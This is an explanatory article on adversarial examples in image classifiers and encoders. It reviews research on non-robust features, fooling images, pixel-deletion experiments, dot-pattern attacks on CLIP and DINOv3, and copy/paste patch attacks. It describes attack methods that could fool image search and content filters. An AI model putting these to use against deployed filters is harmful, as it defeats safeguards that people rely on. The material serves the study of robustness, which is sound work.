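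The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why the network gives weight to such faint patterns in the first place. Ilyas and colleagues propose that the patterns really do predict the class. They call a feature useful if the average of

y × f(x)

is positive, where f(x) is the value of the feature for image x, and y is +1 for members of the class and −1 for everything else. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted small change to every image. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. They help with ordinary photographs, and an attacker can reverse them without a person noticing.

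To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each image in a training set until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that looked like a cat to people might now be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues picked the new label at random, so the visible animal was almost no help in predicting the label. In a stricter version, they gave all images of one class the same new label, so that every cat became a "dog". A network that learned to go by the visible cat would call ordinary cats dogs, so any correct answers on ordinary photographs have to come from the faint changes. The stricter version matters because, as they acknowledge, a little useful information about the visible object can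 leak into the random version.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and added a third kind of training set. For this set, they altered images to fool one network without changing the answers of other networks that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. They call these images "adversarial bugs" because they exploit a flaw in one network rather than a pattern that all of the networks learn.

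| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Part of ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered, one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Bugs, random new labels | – | – | 11.3% |
| Bugs, one fixed new label per class | – | – | 7.8% |

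Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The stricter version scores far higher in both studies, which is hard to explain unless the faint changes carry real information about the classes. If they do, the altered panda image and photographs of gibbons share a property that people can't see.

The new networks learned nothing from the bugs, so this can't be the whole explanation. The bugs are also more fragile than ordinary adversarial examples. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the pictures, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, while 86% of the bugs went back to the correct one. Bugs are less common under stronger attacks. With changes of up to 3/255 of the brightness range, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the other networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255, the strength that most CIFAR-10 tests use.

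People may be able to recognise the features involved. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn and Lee, 2022) took many noisy copies of each picture, computed the changes that would fool several networks, and averaged those changes. The averages showed faint outlines of the original objects with their brightness reversed, as if the attack were erasing what the networks relied on. For one dog, only the face appeared. Other networks, given only these averages with the brightness reversed back, identified the original class with an average accuracy of up to 63%, compared with about 9% for changes computed in the usual way. However, averaging favours whatever the networks have in common. The attacks also only had to remove the correct answer, so the results are weaker evidence about the patterns that push a picture towards a chosen class.

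Trying to remove non-robust features from the training images makes a classifier only somewhat more robust. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt a training set from the features that a robust classifier uses, and ordinary training on it gave a network some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a network classified 42% of images correctly under attacks of 3/255, but only 2% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network classified 62% correctly. They conclude that the supposedly clean images still contain non-robust features. The network learns these features again because the loss does not penalize their use.

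### Changes that the network ignores

A classifier that relies on a few cues should also be insensitive to changes in everything else. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for changes to a picture that alter its true class but not the network's prediction, the reverse of the panda example.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards no information, so it can run backwards from its output to an image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers are the class scores, and the rest have no effect on the answer. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second photograph, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first. A search by small steps produced nearly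 the same result for an ordinary ResNet152, a deeper version of ResNet50.

Some loss of information is unavoidable, because any network that reduces more than 100,000 numbers to 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores. But the scores leave out a striking amount of the visible picture, including information about the class. In one comparison, a second classifier that used only the numbers the original discarded did better than the original.

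Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, which does not reward a network for using every property that distinguishes the classes. They showed this by adding a single pixel to each training picture of a handwritten digit, whose position indicated the label. A ResNet made no errors on these pictures, but it misclassified 74% of new digits when the pixel was removed, although the digits were intact. The wasp program's learning rule may explain why. Once the pixel has pushed the confidence close to 1, the factor (1 − confidence) is close to 0, and the shape of the digit adds almost nothing to the weights.

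Changing the loss to penalise information about the class in the discarded numbers reduced the error, from 57% to 35% with the invertible network. Natural photographs rarely contain a cue as simple as a perfectly reliable pixel, so networks trained on them probably have to use more cues, though still far fewer than the photographs contain.

Adversarial training doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to withstand small changes are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class. A network that has learned to keep its output the same after any small change will do so even when the change alters the true class.

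### How many images does a network accept?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure everything that a network accepts as a member of a class. Their "perceptual manifold" is the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with a confidence above 0.9:

accepted set = {x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

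An image x is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, where D is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The network's confidence that x belongs to class c is p(c | x).

Nobody can list such a set, so the researchers sampled it. They started with a noise image made of random values between 0 and 1 and calculated which small change would raise the logarithm of the confidence fastest. They made that change, moved any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeated these steps until the confidence passed 0.9. They did this with new noise images to collect up to a million samples.

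Their main measure of how widely the samples spread is the participation ratio. A standard calculation finds D perpendicular directions and the variance of the samples along each one, written λ. Then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio is 3 when three directions have equal variance and 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, so the ratio counts the directions but gives less weight to those with less variance.

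| Network | Numbers per image | Ratio for accepted images | Ratio for natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ResNet50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

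The natural photographs are real members of the class and serve as a proxy for the images people accept. A second measure of dimension, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks accept exponentially many images that people would not.

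CLIP, a network trained without a fixed list of classes, scores how well an image fits a caption. With a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", ordinary photographs score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues accepted only images that scored above 0.6. All the accepted images looked like noise, yet they scored about twice as high as real photographs, which makes them a kind of supernormal stimulus.

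As a control, the researchers used a meaningless string of letters as the caption. The set of accepted images had the same dimension as the sets for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The high dimension is therefore unlikely to reflect the variety of bedrooms, and measuring it reveals little about any particular concept.

The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different degrees of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The attacks could change each number in an image by up to 8/255. The accepted sets of networks with higher robust accuracy had lower dimension, although nobody had trained the networks for that. The relation is loose for individual classes. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to 3,000 for frogs. In one with 71%, it fell to 140 for horses, 133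 for dogs and 80 for deer, and the researchers could recognise the animals in some of those samples. Testing whether other people recognise what robust classifiers recognise requires separate experiments.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples. The more of the space a set fills, the closer every other image lies to it. To make this precise, they replace the accepted set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and place it at random among images of D numbers. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

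(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average once the difference is squared. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, and each of those contributes 1/6. In the other d directions, a random image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

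For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which is nearly as large as the 512 between two random images. For d = 3,060, it is 12/6 = 2.

The second term depends on the ellipsoid's size. Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30 so that the volume of a full-dimensional ellipsoid would roughly match their estimate for the ordinary network. This makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, √(d/6) is 1.8, so the second term is 0 and the total stays at 509. For d = 3,060, √(d/6) is 22.6, so the second term is about 11 and the total is 13. Their simulation with a full-dimensional ellipsoid gave about 50. The formula gives too low a total because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, while a random image lies outside the ellipsoid mainly along the short radii. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, close to the simulated value.

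High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring a set close. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would lie at a squared distance of about 468, hardly nearer than the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. A squared distance of 50 is also too large to explain adversarial examples, because the attacks can change each of the 3,072 numbers by at most 8/255, which covers a squared distance of only 3.

Real networks are more vulnerable than the ellipsoid suggests. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far their samples had moved from the noise. The squared distance fell from about 600 for the accepted sets of lowest dimension towards zero for those of highest dimension. Distances to the class "truck" were slightly shorter when the starting points were photographs of other things instead of noise. So ordinary networks accept images very close to almost any image, but the ellipsoid doesn't establish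 that dimension is the reason.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise?

A sample that starts as noise and moves only a short way is still mostly noise. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, and a million images of it would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's figure of 3,060 is almost the same, so it may describe the starting points more than the accepted set. The same problem weakens the comparison of the 18 networks. A network can reshape the noise more when a sample has to move further, so the method itself produces some link between distance and dimension.

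An older method, by a group that included two of the same researchers, doesn't start from noise, so noise in the starting image can't explain its result. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues began with a training photograph of a different class and searched only the images they could reach from it by moving along a small number of random directions. The fewer directions they needed to find an image that the network classified as the target with 50% confidence, the higher the dimension of the accepted set. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class, which puts the dimension above 3,000.

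However, Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation to robustness. Networks that coped better with random noise and other image corruptions had higher-dimensional accepted sets. So did networks trained on more data, while those trained on random labels had lower-dimensional ones. Random corruption is a different test from a worst-case attack, and few conclusions about one apply to the other. But high dimension also accompanies better learning, so it can't simply be a defect.

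The comparison with people is also flawed, because people recognise cats in sketches, blurred pictures and heavy noise, so photographs are only part of what they accept. If a class of photographs has a participation ratio of 10, adding independent noise with the same total variance as the photographs raises the ratio to about 40. Five times as much noise raises it to about 320, which is higher than the 250 for the most robust networks. Nobody has sampled the human set as Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks', by starting with noise and stopping as soon as a person sees a cat. Until somebody does, the gap between 10 and 3,060 can't be taken as a measure of how much people and machines differ, and the most robust networks may not differ from people on this measure.

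The samples are stronger evidence than their dimension. Ordinary networks give confidence above 0.9 to images that look like noise, for every class that Salvatore and colleagues tried. People don't see a cat in the noise images classified as cats, even by a standard loose enough to include sketches and bad photographs. Adversarial training moves these images further away, as expected if they exist because ordinary training never penalizes them.

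## How little of the target can an image contain and still be accepted?

One way to find how little of the target a network will accept is to start with an image that contains none of it and change the image until the network accepts it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and called the results "fooling images". They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to copies of its images and keeps the version that gets the highest confidence for each class. In one version, every pixel started as random noise and changed independently. In the other, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

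A classifier for handwritten digits gave 99.99% confidence to images that looked nothing like digits, both those made of independent pixels and those made of patterns. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, was harder to fool. With independent pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes passed 99%. With patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

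The patterned images often contained some of the target's features. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People would not have named these objects unprompted, but once they knew the class they could often see why the network had chosen it. The orange is a shared property, case (a) in the opening section, while the blue is a spurious cue, case (b). Repetition also helped, since the network's confidence in many images fell slightly when the researchers erased some of the repeated elements. An image with more buttons than any real remote control exaggerates the cue, like the object 1.5 times as yellow as a wasp.

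Some of these images also fooled networks that were not used to make them. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the ImageNet images. Two networks with different designs did so for 17% to 21% of the images, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained new networks with fooling images as an extra class. For digits, fifteen rounds of this made no difference. For ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. The new network may mainly have learned to detect the pattern generator, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of generator into the extra class.

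### Deleting pixels while the confidence holds

The opposite approach starts with a real photograph and removes as much as possible. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that satisfy

confidence in the original label, given only these pixels ≥ threshold

when the average value over all images replaces every other pixel. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so their program works greedily:

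1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and measure the confidence without it.
2. Delete the pixel whose absence lowers the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels remain, recording the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one deleted, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

A single 299 × 299-pixel ImageNet picture would need about 4 billion runs of the network. For these pictures, the program instead calculated how sensitive the confidence was to masking each pixel, and used those sensitivities to delete 100 pixels at a time.

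On CIFAR-10, three networks needed an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26 out of 1,024, to keep a confidence of 99%. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% to keep a confidence of 90%. The average was 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, but 40% for "English foxhound".

Four volunteers correctly identified 19% of CIFAR-10 images when shown only 5% of the pixels, and 68% when shown half. Guessing would have scored 10%. With 5% of the pixels, the networks lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, and their average confidence rose slightly. But the program had kept the pixels the networks relied on, so the comparison favours them, and people might have done better with a different 5%.

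In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a classifier to keep its top label, at any confidence. They covered large blocks of a photograph and subdivided the blocks that mattered. Across 15 ImageNet classifiers, the average set ranged from 5% of the image for ConvNeXt, a large network, to 25% for a network in the Inception family. These sizes are upper limits, because a greedy search can miss smaller sets.

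Inception v3 needed 24% in this study, even though it had met a stricter requirement with 9%. Part of the difference may come from the photographs, since Carter and colleagues included only those that the network had classified with at least 90% confidence. The search method probably matters too. Deleting pixels one at a time or in small batches can leave scattered dots, while starting with blocks is more likely to leave compact areas.

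The two studies also disagree about images that the network got wrong. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for these images, while Kelly and colleagues found larger ones. A network is often unsure of the images it gets wrong, so covering a small area may be enough to change its top label. That could explain the larger sets that Kelly and colleagues found, but the effect would not appear in a comparison limited to confident answers.

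### What the remaining pixels contain

A network can keep its answer when none of the object is left, by relying on spurious cues alone. In the ImageNet sets that Carter and colleagues found, many of the surviving pixels lay near the edges of the picture. They followed the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and consisted of sky for a traffic light. Kelly and colleagues, however, cite earlier tests in which the pixels found by their method almost always lay inside or overlapped an outline that people had drawn around the object.

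Carter and colleagues tested whether the sets carry real information about the classes by reducing every CIFAR-10 image to 5% of its pixels and training new networks on the results. These networks classified reduced test images about as accurately as ordinary networks classify complete ones. The researchers concluded that the sets contain genuine statistical patterns. But a program had chosen the pixels to preserve one network's prediction, so the positions of the kept pixels may reveal that prediction. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a retrained network can infer the class from the positions of the masked pixels alone.

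The accuracy figures suggest that when one network is used to choose the pixels another trains on, the choice passes on some of the first network's answers. ResNet20, a small network, classifies 92.5% of complete CIFAR-10 images correctly. When it trained on the 5% of pixels chosen with a larger network, ResNet18, it reached 94.9%, almost the same as ResNet18's own 94.8% on those pixels. In the reverse case, ResNet18 fell from 95.2% on complete images to 92.5% on the pixels chosen with ResNet20. Deleting 95% of a picture can't add information about the object, so ResNet20's improvement must have come from how the pixels were chosen.

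Pixels chosen at random provide better evidence, because the choice of pixels can't reveal the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image's pixels classified 50% to 54% of the test images correctly. A few scattered pixels therefore carry some information about the class, though much less than the main result suggests.

Without retraining, other networks mostly misclassify images reduced to the chosen pixels. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel sets with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 with different random starting weights was only 25.8% accurate on them.

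### Burying the object

Adding to a photograph can also make its content unrecognisable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, repeatedly changes a photograph in the direction that keeps the loss for the correct label low, and pushes the result back out whenever it comes within a set distance of the original. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave the correct label with almost 100% confidence when the change was about as large as the picture's content and the picture looked like coloured noise.

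A separately trained network still recognised 49% of the most heavily altered images, so some of the object remained. It recognised only about 15% of images with random noise of the same strength, so the attack hid the object less thoroughly than noise did. Even so, the first network's confidence did not reflect the loss. In a pilot test, five people did much worse than the first network. On ImageNet photographs, a second network kept the label for only about 10% of the altered images, and for none of those with the largest changes.

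### Building an image from a blank canvas

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, made fooling images with a much simpler search than evolution. Their program starts with a black image, picks a random pixel and colour channel (red, green or blue), and changes that channel's value to a random number. It keeps the change only if the classifier's confidence in a chosen class rises.

After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 97% for AlexNet, 98% for ResNet50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a vision transformer. The program had changed between 1.25% and 3.6% of the pixels. The mean was lower for AlexNet (75%) and ResNet50 (80%) because the search failed for some classes.

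Given 150,000 tries, the program also fooled networks retrained with a class for fooling images. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which leaves the network's features unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new ImageNet network, which may be why their defense worked better.

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, extended the method to encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and aims to give similar things similar lists. Image search engines and filters can compare embeddings directly, without a fixed set of classes. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

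similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The researchers tested OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, and DINOv3, which learned from images without captions or labels. OpenCLIP's targets were captions. Some had the form "a photo of a…" followed by an ImageNet class name, and others came from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of 50 photographs of an ImageNet class.

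Each search began with a white canvas of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, or "pixel-channels". In each of 50,000 tries per target, the program changed one value at random and kept the change only if the similarity to the target rose. It did not need access to the encoder's weights. The result looks like a white page with a few coloured dots.

| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet captions | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet photographs |
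|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, white canvas | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Mean similarity, finished image | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Mean similarity, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Target ranked first of 1,000 | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Target in the first five | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Ranked first, random dots | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
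| Ranked first, black canvas | 35.3% | 19.6% | 69.4% |
| Ranked first, canvas of random noise | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A change of 0.29% is about 440 colour values. For OpenCLIP, the finished images scored higher on average than real photographs of the target. For DINOv3, they scored lower on average, but their median was higher, at 0.64 compared with 0.61 for the photographs.

The ranking compares 1,000 targets for one image. It does not show that the image would come first in a search for the caption, where it would have to outscore every photograph. The similarities are a better guide to how it would do in that search, and they suggest it would outscore many photographs.

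The random-dot controls had as many changed values as the finished images, but in random places and colours. They did no better than chance, so the result depends on which dots the search keeps. It also depends on a plain background, since the same search achieved almost nothing on a canvas of random noise.

### One image for many captions

A single image can fit many unrelated captions better than the pictures those captions describe. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that repeatedly finds the caption an image fits worst and changes the pixels to improve that fit.

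Researchers made one image to match the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. The real paintings scored about 0.3 with their own titles, while the artificial image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten. Another image, made to match 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.9% of the test photographs in those classes. It also outscored an average of 87% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted classes.

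Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to a gap between CLIP's image and caption embeddings. The two sets occupy separate regions, so even a well-matched photograph scores low, and an unnatural image can lie closer to the captions than any photograph does. To test this, they shifted the two sets towards each other. The image that had outscored 99.9% of photographs then outscored only 3.2%. New images made for the adjusted network still outscored up to 63%, but the adjustment had closed only part of the gap.

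The SPOOK results give some support to this explanation. When the target in OpenCLIP was an image embedding instead of a caption, the success rate on ImageNet fell from 94% to 28%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked on DINOv3, which has no captions. Such images may be easy to find because there are so many of them. Salvatore and colleagues measured a very high dimension for CLIP's accepted images, which would suggest this.

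### Is any of the target left?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether their dots are a weak version of the target by averaging the pixels of each finished image with those of a real photograph of the target, in varying proportions. The similarity score often dropped sharply, to below that of either image, and recovered only when the photograph made up most of the blend. They concluded that the dots and the photograph reach a high score in different ways.

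The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. If the encoder were linear, the embedding of a blend would be the weighted average of the two images' embeddings. As long as both images had a positive similarity to the target, no blend could score below the lower of the two, whether or not the images had anything in common. A drop therefore shows that the encoder is not linear and that the effect of the dots depends on what surrounds them, which the failure on noise had already shown. A real fragment of a spaniel might also lose its effect under a half-transparent photograph of another spaniel. The experiment needed to blend two real photographs of the target for comparison, but did not.

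Results from other networks are more informative, because a recognisable part of a spaniel should count as evidence of a spaniel for any network that has learned the class.

| Image | What it visibly contains | Accepted by another network | Guessing | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved pattern | Some colours and parts of the target | 17–21% | 0.1% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 5% of a photograph's pixels | Scattered pixels | 26–29% | 10% | Carter and colleagues |
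| Dots, between two versions of OpenCLIP | Coloured dots | 0.4–1.1% | 0.1% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Dots, between OpenCLIP and DINOv3 | Coloured dots | 0.2–0.6% | 0.1% | Gupta and colleagues |

By this test, the evolved patterns have a lot in common with the target and the dots have very little. The dots may still contain something of the target, though. When the researchers gave images made for one version of OpenCLIP to another, the intended caption had a median rank of 176 out of 1,000, compared with about 500 for guessing. Perhaps the dots have roughly the right overall colour. The two encoders may also share a sensitivity unrelated to what people would call the target, as the networks in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues did.

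The dots also fail under changes that leave a photograph easy to recognise. In a test with 64 ImageNet captions, ordinary JPEG compression cut the share of targets ranked first from 94% to 14%, and cropping the image to its central 90% cut it to 5%. Freiberger and colleagues found that cropping weakens their images too, and that the information for each caption is spread across the whole picture, so their image is probably not a collage with a small piece of each painting.

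The dots therefore belong mainly in case (c), unnatural patterns. They don't usefully match part of the target, except perhaps in a trace of colour. A set of pixels cut from a photograph belongs in case (a) if the pixels come from the object, because it then contains part of the target, and in case (b) if they come from the bamboo or the sky.

But a piece of a photograph does not always preserve a property of the object shown. Two dozen scattered pixels keep their original colours but lose the edges and textures around them, and the blank area creates new edges. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that shapes created by masking can affect a network's classification. When black or grey covered an object with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses or an obelisk, the shape of the covered area still helped the network identify the object.

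A network may therefore accept a very small set of pixels partly because the dots form an unnatural pattern on grey, which would explain why other networks so often reject it. If so, the 2% figure for CIFAR-10 is too low an estimate of how much of the target is needed. The sets of 5% to 25% that Kelly and colleagues found are probably a safer guide for ImageNet, although their surroundings are also blank and the network sometimes keeps the top label with very low confidence.

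## How are the cues that fool an image classifier found, and how is the finding checked?

Naming a cue is useful if it lets a person predict how the classifier will treat new pictures. Pixel noise like that in the panda picture rarely allows this, because no single part of the picture causes the error. The noise usually looks like static when amplified enough to see, so a person has nothing to describe or look for in other pictures. Menn and Lee found recognisable outlines only by averaging many such noise patterns.

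Casper and colleagues therefore searched for changes that people can see and describe, and that still work when the background, position and lighting vary.

### Steering an image generator

They used BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers into a picture resembling a photograph. Between its layers is an internal code, a grid of numbers from which the later layers draw the picture. Changing a pixel alters one dot, but changing the code can alter a whole stripe or an area of fur. The method searches for a useful change to the code, called δ:

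1. Add δ to the code and let the generator draw a small square picture, the patch.
2. Rotate, blur or recolour the patch at random, and paste it somewhere at random in a photograph.
3. Run the photograph through the classifier and calculate the loss.
4. Calculate how each number in δ affects the loss, adjust δ slightly to lower it, and repeat with other photographs.

The loss has one term for fooling the classifier and four for the appearance of the patch:

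loss = average of (−ln p) + λ₁ × V + λ₂ × F + λ₃ × H + λ₄ × ln q

Here p is the classifier's confidence that the photograph with the patch belongs to the target class. The first term is the cross-entropy from ordinary training, with the target class in place of the correct label. The average covers many photographs, distortions and positions, so a patch that works in only one place scores badly. V is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises fine, noisy texture.

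The other three terms disguise the patch. F is high when a network trained to detect generated pictures classifies the patch as fake. H, the entropy, is high when a classifier spreads its confidence over many classes, so penalising it favours patches that look like one definite thing. q is a classifier's confidence that the patch alone shows the target class. Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers ln q by 3.9, so the search favours patches that look like something else. The λs are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts.

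Without the penalty on q, the search could produce a picture of the target itself. The network may well classify a bee picture with a fly pasted into it as "fly", but that would reveal nothing surprising about the network. Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers to assess the disguise because they found that this made the results easier to interpret.

The square patches covered a sixteenth of the image. The researchers also tried changing one region of a generated picture by replacing a block of the generator's code partway through, and cutting out the tenth of the pixels that this altered most. These changes could cover an eighth of the image, but the square patches generally worked best.

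### What the generator adds

To find out which parts of the method matter, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of it. One was the full method, and another adjusted pixels instead of the generator's code. Three versions each left out one disguise term, and a sixth left out all three. The seventh left out the generator as well, which reduced it to a method that Brown and colleagues had published in 2017. For each version, the researchers made patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not classify as the target when given the patch alone. They then tested every patch in 100 photographs.

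The 2017 method, which searches over pixels, raised the confidence in the target least. Every picture a generator can draw is also a set of pixels, so this search could in principle find the same patches. Its poor results must therefore come from getting stuck on weaker ones. Some of the other versions fooled the network more strongly but produced fewer well-disguised patches.

The full method and the version without F produced the most realistic patches, which suggests that F adds little. However, realism was measured by another network's confidence (Inception v3) in the class that the patch appeared to show. This is a doubtful substitute for human judgment, since the patches are designed to exploit differences between networks and people.

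In the comparison from the opening section, real pictures of the target, used as patches, produced a confidence of only 0.0024 in the target class. Pieces cut from the centre of such pictures produced 0.0018. An equal split among 1,000 classes would give each 0.001. The artificial patches did far better, much as a supernormal stimulus can outdo the real thing, so they can't be working merely as small copies of the target. But the real pictures were a random sample, while the search had optimised every artificial patch.

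The ten printed patches kept more than half of the effect they had in digital form. Across 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The standard deviation was about as large as the mean, so the effect varied greatly between photographs.

### The copy/paste check

A successful patch doesn't reveal which of its features changed the prediction. If patches that make a classifier label bees as flies contain coloured discs, the cue may be the discs or some faint texture that nobody has noticed. The copy/paste check tests a proposed cue with a natural object. A person looks at several patches for the same pair of classes, guesses what they have in common, finds photographs of a real object with that property, and pastes them into new pictures. If the guess is right, the prediction should change as expected.

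For bees and flies, the patches suggested coloured discs, so the object tested was a traffic light. Adding one to a picture changed the classifier's output from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly". The patches for turning Indian elephants into African elephants suggested the colour blue, and pasting a blue object into pictures of Indian elephants had the predicted effect. These tests are informative because few people would have thought of either combination without the patches.

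The evidence is weaker than it looks. Casper and colleagues tried each object in 50 photographs and displayed the six in which the network's confidence in the target class rose most. If the effects followed a bell curve, the best six of 50 would average more than one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so they are weak evidence about the other 44. The network's confidence in its answer for the bee was also low initially, which probably made that answer easier to change.

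A person also chose the objects from up to ten pictures per case, so a chosen picture may have worked for a reason unrelated to the guess. A fourth case, which tried to turn traffic lights into flies, failed, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers.

Even a natural object may contain hidden motifs. A picture of a traffic light contains three discs, but also a dark casing, straight edges and perhaps some sky, and it covers part of the bee. Pasting in the casing without the discs, the discs without the casing, and an unrelated object of the same size would help show which of these affects the classifier.

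### An automatic search through real pictures

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE, uses artificial patches as a guide to real pictures that affect the network in a similar way:

1. Make 30 artificial patches for a pair of classes and keep the ten that work best.
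2. Record the activity in the network's second-to-last layer for these patches and for 265,457 real pictures.
3. Select the 300 real pictures whose activity is most similar, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest classes.
4. Paste all 300 into 50 photographs of the original class and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

A person sees only the final ten pictures and describes what they share. The method found working pictures for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of. In most cases, the pictures showed features similar to the ones people had found.

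The researchers then paired every ImageNet class with the five classes that the network most often confused with it, giving 5,000 pairs and 50,000 selected pictures. They defined a picture's success rate as how often the network chose the target with the picture pasted in, minus how often it did so without. Of the selected pictures, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%. The researchers also selected pieces of real target pictures just as strictly, and 10.4% of those had a success rate that high. Pictures chosen partly because the network did not take them for the target therefore reached 50% about two thirds as often as pieces of the target itself.

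The 10.4% result came from more favorable conditions than the earlier figure of 0.0024. The pasted pictures covered about 15% of the image instead of 6%, the two classes were similar, and the researchers kept only the best candidates. A visible piece of the target can sway a network under these conditions, but it has almost no effect when it is small, unselected and surrounded by something unrelated.

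Unrelated classes were much harder. In 100 attempts to turn clothing into traffic objects, such as a bikini into a fire engine, only one of 1,000 selected pictures succeeded at least half the time, while the artificial patches usually did. The gap may mean that the 265,457 pictures lacked the right features, or that the artificial patches partly rely on patterns that no natural object has.

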